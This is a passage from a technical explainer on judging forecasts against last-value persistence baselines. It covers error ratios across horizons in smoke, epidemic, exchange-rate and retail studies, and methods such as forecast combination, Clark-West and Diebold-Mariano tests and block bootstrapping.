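The network's error ratio is already below one at the first step and keeps falling at later steps. A fire front can move by a grid cell in a day, and persistence then makes two errors, forecasting fire in the cell the front left and no fire in the cell it entered. The network's margin over persistence was smaller on a grid ten times coarser, where a front that moves a short distance usually stays in the same cell.

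### Wildfire smoke at 6, 12 and 24 hours

Smoke also changes slowly from hour to hour, so smoke forecasts might be expected to follow the radar pattern. Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, tested forecasts of fine-particle pollution at 79 monitoring stations in California between 2013 and 2025. Each forecast used the previous 48 hours of readings, and the baseline was last-value persistence. They grouped the data by fire, so that no model trained on the episode it had to forecast.

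They compared neural networks trained on this smoke data with *time-series foundation models*, which are large networks trained on huge collections of unrelated series that can forecast a new series without further training. The best network trained on the smoke data was a BiLSTM, which reads the history forwards and backwards. The errors below are averages over the three horizons, in micrograms per cubic metre.

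| Forecast | MAE | Ratio to persistence | RMSE | Ratio to persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value persistence | 6.44 | 1 | 16.23 | 1 |
| BiLSTM, trained on smoke | 5.16 | 0.80 | 12.58 | 0.78 |
| TimesFM | 5.56 | 0.86 | 14.37 | 0.89 |
| Moirai-2 | 5.60 | 0.87 | 14.42 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 5.92 | 0.92 | 14.95 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 5.61 | 0.87 | 23.45 | 1.44 |
| Chronos-2, with extra training on smoke | 5.43 | 0.84 | 15.67 | 0.97 |

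Every model beat persistence on MAE. Persistence could still have won early on, because the 6-hour figure averages the errors over the first six hours, and a model could lose in the first hour and still have a ratio below one. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) recommends assessing pollution forecasts horizon by horizon for a similar reason.

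Huang and colleagues trained the BiLSTM to forecast the change from the latest reading, so an output of zero reproduces persistence. This gives it some protection against falling behind persistence at the shortest horizons. The radar network had to produce the whole map from scratch.

Huang and colleagues also say that Time-MoE did worse than persistence at the longer horizons, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. If its MAE was no lower than persistence's at both 12 and 24 hours, it would have to be at least 1.56 lower at 6 hours to produce the overall average. But the BiLSTM, which had a lower MAE than every foundation model, had an MAE of 4.53 at 6 hours. The persistence MAE would then have to be at least 6.09 at 6 hours and only about 6.6 on average at the two longer horizons, which is an implausibly small increase.

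Chronos-2 had a lower MAE than persistence but a higher RMSE, because a small number of its forecasts were very far off. The problem grew with the horizon. At 24 hours its squared error was nearly twice that of a constant forecast equal to the test-period average. Extra training on smoke data removed most of these large errors.

### Below one first, above one later

A model that extends a trend can do well until the trend ends. Suppose an epidemic has been growing by 20% a week, has reached 1,000 cases, and will peak in two weeks. A trend forecast continues that growth past the peak, while last-value persistence forecasts 1,000 cases for every week to come.

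| Weeks ahead | Actual cases | Trend forecast | Trend miss | Persistence miss | Ratio of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,180 | 1,200 | 20 | 180 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,440 | 190 | 250 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1,150 | 1,728 | 578 | 150 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 950 | 2,074 | 1,124 | 50 | 22.5 |

The trend forecast keeps rising after the peak. Persistence has a particularly small error at four weeks because cases happen to have returned to their starting level by then.

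Most weeks in an epidemic are not turning points, so pooling many forecasts gives less extreme ratios than a missed peak alone. Suppose an evaluator adds a second forecast, also from 1,000 cases, in a wave that continues to grow by exactly 20% a week. The trend forecast is perfect, and persistence misses by 200, 440, 728 and 1,074 cases at one, two, three and four weeks. Pooling the misses from both forecasts gives ratios of 0.05, 0.28, 0.66 and 1.00. The trend model is well ahead at the shorter horizons, but at four weeks the missed peak offsets the perfect forecast of growth, and the model only matches persistence.

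### What the COVID-19 and influenza forecasts show

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran with university researchers, collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the Hub's baseline, which is last-value persistence with an uncertainty range based on past weekly changes. The Hub's evaluators scored forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error. Dividing a model's WIS by the baseline's gives a ratio that works like the relative MAE.

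*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. Averaged over those horizons, only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for individual states, and 11 beat it nationally. Teams most often forecast a further increase for weeks when cases were actually at their peak, as in the trend example.

Most teams forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling, which was a bigger problem than overshooting the peak. The flat baseline, which always forecasts no change, still scored better than most teams in those periods. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's wider uncertainty ranges. A team whose central forecast was more accurate than the baseline's could therefore still have a ratio above one if its range was too narrow.

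In September 2021 the Hub stopped including case forecasts beyond one week in its main *ensemble*, which combines the teams' forecasts, because they were unreliable. It also dropped hospitalisation forecasts beyond 14 days. Over the whole period, however, the four-week ensemble beat the baseline on average for the country, for states and for counties, so the decision does not show that the ratio rose above one after a week. Lopez and colleagues report worse scores at four weeks than at one, but the baseline's score also gets worse with the horizon.

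For forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, the ratios changed with horizon in the opposite direction from the trend example. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models with the baseline over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
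| Models that beat the baseline | 11 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best model's average WIS | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Best model's ratio to the baseline | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Most models had a ratio above one at one week and below one at four weeks. Deaths follow reported cases by several weeks, so case counts gave the models that used them information about future deaths that the latest death count lacked. That information helped less one week ahead because deaths had usually changed less by then. The baseline also made large errors after a state reported a backlog of deaths in a single week, because it copied the spike into all four weeks of its forecast.

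The models still did badly at turning points. In four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the bias was larger at four weeks than at one. The average over 79 weeks hides this because rapid changes were relatively rare.

The share of influenza models that beat the baseline can depend on the season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models did so in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, when forecasting weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Most models were less accurate at the longer horizons, but as with COVID-19 cases, we can't tell from that alone whether their ratios rose.

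The epidemic evaluations support the idea that forecasts fail at turning points, but they do not show the average ratio rising above one as the horizon grows. A forecast that extends a trend shows this rise around a peak, and whether it also appears in the average depends on how many peaks the test period contains.

### Errors that build up step by step

A clearer example of a rising ratio comes from simulated robots. In *When Should a World Model Move?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a group of neural networks on recordings of three simulated walking, running and hopping robots. The networks predicted how each robot's position and speed would change, given the commands it received. For longer forecasts, each prediction became the starting point for the next. Persistence assumed that the robot stayed in its initial state. The errors below are squared errors, adjusted for the scale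 of each variable.

| Steps ahead | Network error | Persistence error | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.481 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.793 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 1.401 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.552 | 1.919 | 0.54 |

Between 10 and 20 steps, the persistence error rose by 37%, while the network error increased nearly sevenfold. An error at one step gives the next prediction a slightly wrong starting point, so errors can build up. The ratio was still well below one at 20 steps, and these results do not show whether it would later exceed one.

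In the Swiss load study, the ratio for ARMAX rose above one after the first few steps, probably because the baseline was daily persistence, whose error, unlike the model's, did not grow with the horizon.

### Near one at every horizon: exchange rates and share prices

Exchange rates are the classic example of a series close to a random walk, where even the best model can barely improve on the last value. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared economic and statistical models with a random walk in forecasting the dollar's value against the pound, the German mark, the yen and an average of several currencies. None of the models did consistently better than the random walk at horizons from one to twelve months, even though the economic models used the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would not have known.

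Later economists looked for an advantage at longer horizons. Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that money supplies and incomes helped predict some exchange rates several years ahead, but Lutz Kilian argued in 1999 that the evidence for this was weak. Barbara Rossi's 2013 review, *Exchange Rate Predictability*, concluded that success depended on the currency, the period, the horizon, the model and the test.

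A small amount of estimation error is enough to push a ratio above one in such a series. If a forecaster fits $k$ useless inputs to $n$ past observations, the model's MSE is roughly $1 + k/n$ times that of the random walk, so

$$\text{nRMSE} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{k}{n}}$$

With five useless inputs and 100 months of data, the ratio is about 1.02. The extra error comes from fitting small chance patterns in the past data that do not continue.

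Time-series foundation models avoid much of this problem because they don't need to be fitted to each new series, but they have not produced large gains on financial data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) cites tests by Konat and Sarwas in which four such models failed to beat the random walk on 19 bonds, currencies and related instruments. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) compares them with the random walk and with smaller networks trained separately for each share. Improvements over the random walk were few and small, and only a minority of the comparisons were statistically significant.

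*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, gives more detail about Alonso and Franklin's tests on five US shares. Foundation models ranked first in eight of ten tasks, but only two comparisons between a model and the random walk showed a significant gain. A model can therefore rank first and still have a ratio close to one. The review also warns that a foundation model's training data may include prices from the test period. Such a leak would make the model look better, so it cannot explain the weak results.

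In studies of returns, which are percentage changes in price, the random walk forecast is a return of zero. Repeating yesterday's return is also a persistence forecast, but a much weaker one if returns on different days are unrelated and average zero. In that case, a model that always forecasts zero has an nRMSE of 0.71 against yesterday's return and 1 against the random walk.

Foundation models can fall slightly behind persistence on simulated random walks. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2 on such series and found that its MAE was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. The ratio fell only to 0.98 when the model was also given a second series containing the future values of the first. On series with trends and cycles, Chronos-2 and two similar models tended to forecast values too close to the past average, which would also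 add error on a random walk.

### Near one at every horizon: slow-moving stock

Xu and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com also forecast quantities of problem stock for 33 products, using data that covered 56 days. The stock was divided into six categories, including goods close to their expiry date, goods kept too long in the warehouse and goods no longer fit for sale. A single model for all six categories did slightly worse than last-value persistence at each horizon.

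| Days ahead | Model MAE | Persistence MAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.030 | 1.027 | 1.003 |
| 7 | 3.967 | 3.958 | 1.002 |
| 14 | 6.850 | 6.837 | 1.002 |
| 30 | 13.759 | 13.737 | 1.002 |

The differences are tiny, but the order was the same when Xu and colleagues trained the model from three different random starting points, used two other error measures and tested a later period. The persistence error grew thirteenfold between 1 and 30 days. With rain and fires, a growing persistence error let the model overtake persistence. That did not happen here, so the model must have had little usable information about the size or direction of the changes.

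The retailer's data did contain information about whether a quantity would change. Xu and colleagues trained separate models to predict this, which scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a change above a randomly chosen case without one. Chance gives 0.5. To improve on persistence, however, a forecaster also needs to know the direction of the change.

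Whether a forecast falls behind persistence also depends on the error measure. The median of the possible outcomes is the forecast with the lowest MAE. Xu and colleagues prove that persistence has the lowest possible MAE whenever the chance of a rise and the chance of a fall are both at most one half. Suppose a stock quantity has a 35% chance of falling by 1, a 40% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of rising by 3. Forecasting the average change, +0.4, gives the lowest RMSE, but the median change is zero, so persistence gives the lowest MAE.

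| Forecast change | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (persistence) | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| +0.4 (average change) | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Ratio | 1.18 | 0.97 |

The forecast of +0.4 beats persistence on RMSE but loses on MAE. If the quantity stays unchanged with a probability $q$ above one half, forecasting a change of $c$ raises the MAE above that of persistence by at least $(2q - 1)|c|$. With $q = 0.8$, forecasting a change of 1 unit adds at least 0.6 to the MAE. A model for a series that rarely changes can therefore fall behind persistence on MAE even if it predicts the average change perfectly.

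Persistence does not always do well when events are rare, as sales of spare parts show. Xu and colleagues tested 2,674 monthly series of car-part sales, most of them with many months of no sales. Persistence had an MAE of 0.573, and forecasting zero every month had an MAE of 0.391, a ratio of 0.68. After a month with a sale, persistence forecasts another sale, which usually does not come. The zero forecast has the lower error because it is close to the median outcome, as persistence was in the stock example. It would be of little use for deciding how many parts to keep.

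### The same horizon on different networks

Whether a model beats a naive forecast depends on more than the horizon. Babai, Babai and Okamura (2026), in *Which Deep Learner?*, tested 14 methods on 11 internet traffic datasets and scored each by its MSE relative to a naive forecast that reuses past values. Two of the datasets had readings every 15 minutes, taken from different networks, and the methods forecast the next six hours. On one, 11 of the 14 methods beat the naive forecast, and the best had an nRMSE of about 0.57. On the other, only one method did, with an nRMSE of 0.99. The horizon and the interval between readings were the same, so the difference comes from the traffic or the data.

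Some of the largest losses to the naive forecast came with too little training data. In one dataset of 12-hour totals, with forecasts covering the next month, four of the methods beat the naive forecast, the best with an nRMSE of about 0.96. A convolutional network that looks for patterns over several time scales had an nRMSE of about 4. Combining readings into 12-hour totals leaves far fewer observations for training, and most of the methods became unstable on such data. The network could have done much better with more data, so the long horizon may not be the reason for its large error.

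## What a ratio above one shows and what it does not

Suppose an electricity company tests a model on a year of six-hour-ahead forecasts and finds an nRMSE of 1.2 against last-value persistence. Repeating the latest reading would have given an RMSE about a sixth smaller than the model's on those targets. This follows from the forecasts and outcomes alone, so it holds whatever caused the model's errors.

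A model with a ratio above one may still contain useful information, and combining its forecasts with the persistence forecasts can improve on persistence alone. The model's errors may come from a bias that is easy to remove, too little training data, or tuning for a different error measure. The ratio may also be above one by chance.

### Combining the model with persistence

Let $p$ be the persistence forecast, $\hat{y}$ the model's forecast and $w$ the weight on the model. The combined forecast is

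$$p + w(\hat{y} - p)$$

A weight of 0 gives persistence and a weight of 1 gives the model. If the last reading is 900 MW and the model forecasts 960 MW, a weight of 0.37 gives 922 MW. The MSE of the combined forecast, with bars for averages over all targets, is

$$\overline{(y-p)^2} - 2w\,\overline{(y-p)(\hat{y}-p)} + w^2\,\overline{(\hat{y}-p)^2}$$

As $w$ varies, this traces a parabola with its lowest point at

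$$w^* = \frac{\overline{(y-p)(\hat{y}-p)}}{\overline{(\hat{y}-p)^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the actual change by the forecast change, so it is positive when the model tends to move away from the old observation in the right direction. Because a parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, the model alone ($w = 1$) has a larger error than persistence ($w = 0$) exactly when $w^*$ is below one half. An nRMSE above one therefore shows only that the best weight on the model is below one half. It does not show that the model adds nothing, which would require a best weight of zero.

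If the errors of both forecasts average zero, the best weight depends on the nRMSE, here called $R$, and on the correlation $c$ between the model's errors and those of persistence:

$$w^* = \frac{1 - cR}{1 + R^2 - 2cR}$$

The denominator is always positive unless the two forecasts are identical, so the model earns a positive weight whenever $c$ is below $1/R$. With $R = 1.2$ and $c = 0.3$, the weight is 0.64 / 1.72, or 0.37. The RMSE of the combination, divided by that of persistence, is

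$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-c^2)}{1 + R^2 - 2cR}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.44 \times 0.91}{1.72}} = 0.87$$

The combined forecast has an error 13% below that of persistence, even though the model's own error is 20% above it. The gain depends heavily on the correlation. For the same ratio of 1.2:

| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the model | RMSE of the combination relative to persistence |
|---|---|---|
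| 0 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.99 |

The boundary here is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A model is on the boundary if its forecast is persistence plus random noise unrelated to what happens next. Above the boundary, the model's best weight is negative, because the model tends to forecast rises before falls and falls before rises.

Real forecasts often have strongly correlated errors, because a sudden power cut or an unexpected cold front makes both forecasts miss in the same direction. A gain of 13% is therefore probably an overestimate for a model with a ratio of 1.2. The forecaster also has to estimate the weight from earlier forecasts, and a poor estimate can cancel a small gain.

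### Removing bias and rescaling

A constant bias can make a well-informed model score worse than persistence. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 20 MW and an autocorrelation of 0.9 at the forecast horizon, so last-value persistence has an RMSE of 8.9 MW. A model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the outcomes but are 10 MW too high on average because a factory closed after the model was trained. The model's RMSE is 11.8 MW and its nRMSE is 1.32. Subtracting 10 MW from every forecast cuts the RMSE to 6.2 MW and the nRMSE to 0.70.

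Mayer and Yang designed a measure that looks past such flaws. It compares the RMSE that a forecast would have after the best shifting and rescaling with the RMSE of the best mix of persistence and the long-run average. Both follow from the earlier formulas. If $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes and $r$ is the autocorrelation, the *potential RMSE skill score* is

$$S_{\text{pot}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-r^2}}$$

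The biased model has a potential skill of $1 - \sqrt{0.0975/0.19}$, or 28%. Using the mix as the reference matters at long horizons, because a weak model can beat last-value persistence there just by being rescaled towards the average.

Mayer and Yang addressed the problem that RMSE skill penalises forecasters who tune their models for MAE. They examined a year of day-ahead solar power forecasts from 32,400 combinations of physical models. The forecast with the lowest RMSE had an ordinary skill of 36.1%, and the one with the lowest MAE had 33.7%. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, so scaling accounted for nearly all of the difference.

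The potential score is designed to be unaffected by bias. If the demand model's forecasts were 100 MW too high instead of 10, its nRMSE would be about 11, but its potential skill would still be 28%. Its potential skill would also stay at 28% if its forecasts swung twice as far from the average as they should, which would raise the nRMSE to 2.24. Mayer and Yang found several solar forecasts with high potential scores and large errors, and advise treating the score as a measure of what a forecast could achieve after correction.

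A forecaster may not have been able to make this correction in time. The score uses the correlation in the test data, and the best shift and scale for those data are known only afterwards, so a forecaster has to estimate both from earlier forecasts. That is easy if the factory closed two years ago. If it closed last week, the earlier forecasts show no bias, and the model's ratio stays above one until enough new errors accumulate.

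### Errors from estimating a model on few data

A model can also lose to persistence because its developers had too few observations to estimate it well. Take a random walk whose changes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per step, so that persistence has an MSE of $h\sigma^2$ over $h$ steps. A forecaster suspects that the series also has a *drift*, a steady average change per step, and estimates it as the average of the last $n$ changes. If the true drift is zero, the estimate still misses zero by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The forecast multiplies that miss by $h$, which adds $h^2\sigma^2/n$ to the MSE. The expected squared ratio is

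$$\frac{h\sigma^2 + h^2\sigma^2/n}{h\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{h}{n}$$

For a forecast ten steps ahead with a drift estimated from 40 steps, the squared ratio is 1.25 and the nRMSE is about 1.12.

Here the ratio is right to favour persistence, because there is no drift to find. But the ratio can also exceed one when the drift is real. A true drift of $\delta$ per step adds $h^2\delta^2$ to the MSE of persistence, so the model has the lower error only if $\delta$ is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the typical error in estimating it. With $\sigma = 10$ MW and a horizon of ten steps, the expected values are:

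| True drift per step | Steps used to estimate it | Persistence MSE | Model MSE | nRMSE | Model MSE after the Clark-West adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 40 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.12 | 1,000 |
| 1 MW | 40 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 1.07 | 900 |
| 1 MW | 400 | 1,100 | 1,025 | 0.97 | 900 |

The second and third rows differ only in the amount of data. The model has the same form in both, and the drift is equally real. In practice the drift is often too small to be worth estimating, at least for currencies. Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, report that every study they know of found that the random walk without drift forecasts better than the one with drift.

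### The Clark-West correction

The last column of the table comes from a method that economists use to allow for estimation error. It applies to *nested* models, where setting some of the larger model's parameters to zero gives the smaller one. The drift model nests persistence because it becomes persistence when the drift is zero. Clark and West point out in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2006; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2007) that if the extra parameters are truly zero, the larger model should have the larger error, because estimating them adds noise. A fair test of whether they are zero should therefore not count that noise against the larger model.

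Their correction subtracts the squared gap between the two forecasts from the model's squared error. For each target, the adjusted difference is

$$f = (y-p)^2 - \left[(y-\hat{y})^2 - (\hat{y}-p)^2\right] = 2(y-p)(\hat{y}-p)$$

For a test at the 5% level, the forecaster averages $f$ over all targets, divides the average by its standard error and rejects persistence if the result exceeds 1.645. Since $f$ is twice the product in the numerator of $w^*$, its average is positive exactly when the model gets a positive weight in combination with persistence.

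Clark and West checked the correction in 48 simulated settings in which the smaller model was true. A test at the 10% level should wrongly reject that model in favour of the larger one in 10% of trials. The median rate was 0.8% without the correction and 8% with it. In a setting where the larger model's true MSE was about 5% lower, a test on 360 forecasts detected the advantage in 3% of trials without the correction and 19% with it, so even the corrected test usually misses an effect this weak.

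They then applied the test to forecasts of US economic growth over 80 quarters. The smaller model used last quarter's growth, and the larger one added an index of economic activity. The larger model's MSE was 3.93 against 3.89 for the smaller, an RMSE ratio of about 1.005, yet the corrected statistic was 2.07, which is evidence for the larger model. The benchmark was a fitted model and not persistence, but the same reasoning applies. The corrected test doesn't always support the larger model. For monthly US stock returns, a model using the ratio of dividends to prices had an RMSE about 1.7% above that of a constant forecast, and its corrected statistic was 0.04.

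Rogoff and Stavrakeva object to how economists interpret the Clark-West test. They argue that it tests whether the series is a random walk, while a forecaster usually wants to know which forecast has the smaller error. They re-examined a model of twelve exchange rates based on the rule that central banks roughly follow when they set interest rates from inflation and output. The test rejected the random walk for ten currencies, but for nine of those ten the model's error was larger than the random walk's, with ratios between 1.006 and 1.068.

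These results are compatible. When Rogoff and Stavrakeva regressed the actual changes on the forecast changes, the coefficient, which is $w^*$, was below or close to 0.5 for all ten currencies. The model's forecasts had the right direction often enough to deserve some weight, but the changes they predicted were about twice as large as they should have been, or larger. The drift table also supports the objection. The adjusted MSE of 900 is lower than the 1,000 that a forecaster who knew the exact drift would face, so no forecaster could achieve it. It is useful for testing but does not measure the model's accuracy.

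Rogoff and Stavrakeva accept that when a result is significant, combining the model with the random walk may improve the forecast. But the right weight is hard to find because the relationship between a model and the exchange rate changes over time. One model that beat the random walk in the 1980s did worse in the 1990s, and their own combined forecast did not beat the random walk consistently across test periods.

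The test's false-alarm rate is also open to question. For the Greek currency, the standard version gave a highly significant statistic of 2.5, while a simulation that imitated the data gave a p-value of 0.70. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis, here a random walk, is true. Clark and West acknowledge having no formal proof that their critical values always work. *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts* (2016) found the false-alarm rate almost always tolerable in simulations, so the Greek case looks like an exception.

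### Why nRMSE and nMAPE can disagree

A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every outcome can still have a ratio above one if the error measure doesn't match the forecast. Suppose demand for a product will be 60 units with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.3 and 300 with probability 0.2. The last value was 60, so the persistence baseline is 60. The forecaster predicts the mean, 120.

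| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (persistence) | 109.5 | 60 | 28% |
| 100 | 93.8 | 60 | 47% |
| 120 (model) | 91.7 | 72 | 68% |
| Ratio of model to persistence | 0.84 | 1.20 | 2.43 |

The same forecast of the same outcomes has an nRMSE of 0.84 and an nMAPE of 2.43. As in the JD.com stock example, the mean has the lowest RMSE and the median has the lowest MAE. Here, any value from 60 to 100 is a median.

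The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is also a median, but one that weights each outcome by one divided by its size. A miss of 10 units therefore counts five times as much when the outcome is 60 as when it is 300. This weighting raises the outcome of 60 from 50% to 69% of the total weight, so the best forecast is exactly 60. No model could have an nMAPE below one here, however much its developers knew about demand.

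nMAPE and nRMSE can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the last value had been 120, persistence would have forecast 120, and a model tuned for MAPE would have forecast 60. The model's nMAPE would be 0.41 and its nRMSE 1.20.

Mayer and Yang call the underlying principle *consistency*, which they take from Allan Murphy. A forecaster has a range of possible outcomes in mind and needs an instruction, such as "give the mean", to reduce it to one number. Mayer and Yang call this instruction a directive, citing Tilmann Gneiting's 2011 work on point forecasts. The evaluator should then use the measure that matches the instruction. Stephan Kolassa, whom Mayer and Yang also cite, argued in 2020 that it makes no sense to judge one set of forecasts by several measures. But Mayer and Yang allow other measures for extra insight, as long as the final judgement is based on the one that the forecaster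 optimised. In their solar data, no single forecast was best on both RMSE and MAE.

Mismatches between the training loss and the scoring metric are common in published comparisons. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that score every method by MAE but train only the proposed method to minimise absolute error, while training all its competitors to minimise squared error. In such a study, a competitor's ratio above one may be a poor guide to how well it would perform if it were also trained to minimise absolute error.

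For series with long right tails, such as sales or electricity prices, a model trained on squared errors tends to forecast above the median, and MAPE penalises that heavily. If nMAPE is above one and nRMSE is below one, the most likely explanation is this mismatch between the training loss and the metric. The forecaster can check by retraining the model for MAPE, or by shifting its forecasts downwards on earlier data and recomputing nMAPE.

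### Whether the gap could be chance

Two forecasts that are equally accurate in the long run will almost never have a ratio of exactly one in a particular test. The usual tool for judging the gap is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each of $n$ targets, the evaluator subtracts the squared error of persistence from that of the model. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these differences, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the statistic as

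$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ steps earlier. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For small samples, evaluators multiply the statistic by a factor below one, which is 0.83 for 44 forecasts at a horizon of eight steps. The evaluator can replace the squared errors with absolute errors or absolute percentage errors to test a gap in MAE or MAPE.

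Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, used the test on forecasts of the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. For each of two kinds of neural network, they averaged the forecasts of ten networks over 966 trading days.

| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | nRMSE | Diebold-Mariano statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
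| Last-value persistence | 53.16 | 1 | | |
| LSTM networks | 53.90 | 1.014 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| Simpler recurrent networks | 53.71 | 1.010 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

Neither gap is significant. Sitaula and Opitz conclude that their test period was too short to show a difference, and they warn against reading the result as proof that the networks match persistence. Their figures for the LSTM networks still imply a 95% range of about 0.99 to 1.03 for the ratio, so these networks may be slightly worse than persistence or equally good, but are very unlikely to be much better.

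Random variation in training also affects the ratio. Across 180 training runs of one type of network, the average RMSE for each of the six network sizes was well above that of persistence, but the best run had an RMSE of 52.99, a ratio of 0.997. Reporting only that run would have made the network appear slightly better than persistence.

### Why overlapping forecasts contain less evidence

The covariances in the formula matter because the same unexpected events affect forecasts for nearby times. A 24-hour forecast issued at noon and another issued at 13:00 have 23 hours in common, and an unexpected storm in that period makes both less accurate. If the autocorrelation of the differences falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 24 hours, the sum in the formula is 24 times the variance alone. The 720 hourly forecasts in a 30-day month then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones,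 and a gap that appears to be five standard errors wide when the covariances are ignored is really about one.

The sum stops at $h - 1$ because the errors of good forecasts should be correlated only when the forecast periods overlap, but this assumption can fail. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) forecasts a measure of price swings averaged over 252 trading days, so outcomes a month apart share most of their days. Its main results therefore allow for dependence over at least 252 days, not just over the forecast horizon.

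Naive benchmarks make the problem worse. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) simulated tests on 50 forecasts, varying how strongly one forecast's advantage over another persisted from one period to the next. A test at the 5% level detected a real difference in 89% of trials when the advantage did not persist, but in only 24% when persistence was moderately strong. When persistence was very strong, the rate of false alarms, where the test found a difference that did not exist, rose from about 5% to 35% or more. These results come from one common way of estimating the variance. Other ways reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

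They found the same thing in forecasts of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters. Two quarters ahead, a simple statistical model had an MSE of 0.35, against 1.42 for a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast was clearly worse at short horizons, but the test still failed to reject equal accuracy there because that forecast's errors lasted for years. Persistent errors can therefore make it harder to show a significant improvement over a poor benchmark than over a good one.

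### Resampling in blocks

A *paired block bootstrap* gives a range for the ratio, which many readers find easier to use than a test statistic. The evaluator divides the test period into blocks of consecutive days, such as weeks, and draws blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as long as the original. The evaluator then computes the ratio on that sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these ratios shows how much the result depends on which weeks were in the test.

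The evaluator draws the model's and persistence's errors for the same days together, because the same days are hard for both. If each forecast's daily errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.5 MW. Drawing them separately would raise that to 14 MW and make the range far too wide.

A block bootstrap needs blocks long enough to keep related errors together, and enough blocks to draw from. With four weeks of data and weekly blocks, only 35 different samples are possible. Coroneo and Iacone cite evidence that the bootstrap is reliable only when the dependence is not too strong for the length of the sample. Resampling errors from July also can't show how a forecast would perform in winter. Lago and colleagues found that studies of electricity prices seldom tested significance and often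 used test periods of a single week. They recommend a test period of at least a year.

### Clear but trivial gaps, and many tests at once

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose a model has an MAE of 5.01 MW and persistence has 5.00 MW over 100,000 independent forecasts, and the differences in absolute error have a standard deviation of 1 MW. The standard error is 0.003 MW, so the 0.01 MW gap is more than three standard errors wide and persistence is almost certainly better. The JD.com stock forecasts had similarly small and consistent gaps, with ratios of about 1.002. A gap of that size shows that the model adds nothing on its own, but the extra error is too small to notice.

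Testing many ratios at once creates the opposite problem. The Swiss load maps have 20,736 cells each. If a model and persistence were equally accurate in every cell, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,000 of them. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests, such as the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. That correction is very strict for a map this size because neighbouring cells contain largely the same information, so testing a few regions chosen in advance makes more sense.

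In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) says that he and Mariano intended their test for comparing forecasts. He thinks researchers misuse it to compare models, for which better methods use all the data. A ratio is limited in the same way because it compares only two sets of forecasts, and the same model with more data or a different training measure would produce another set.

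### When a user has to pick one forecast

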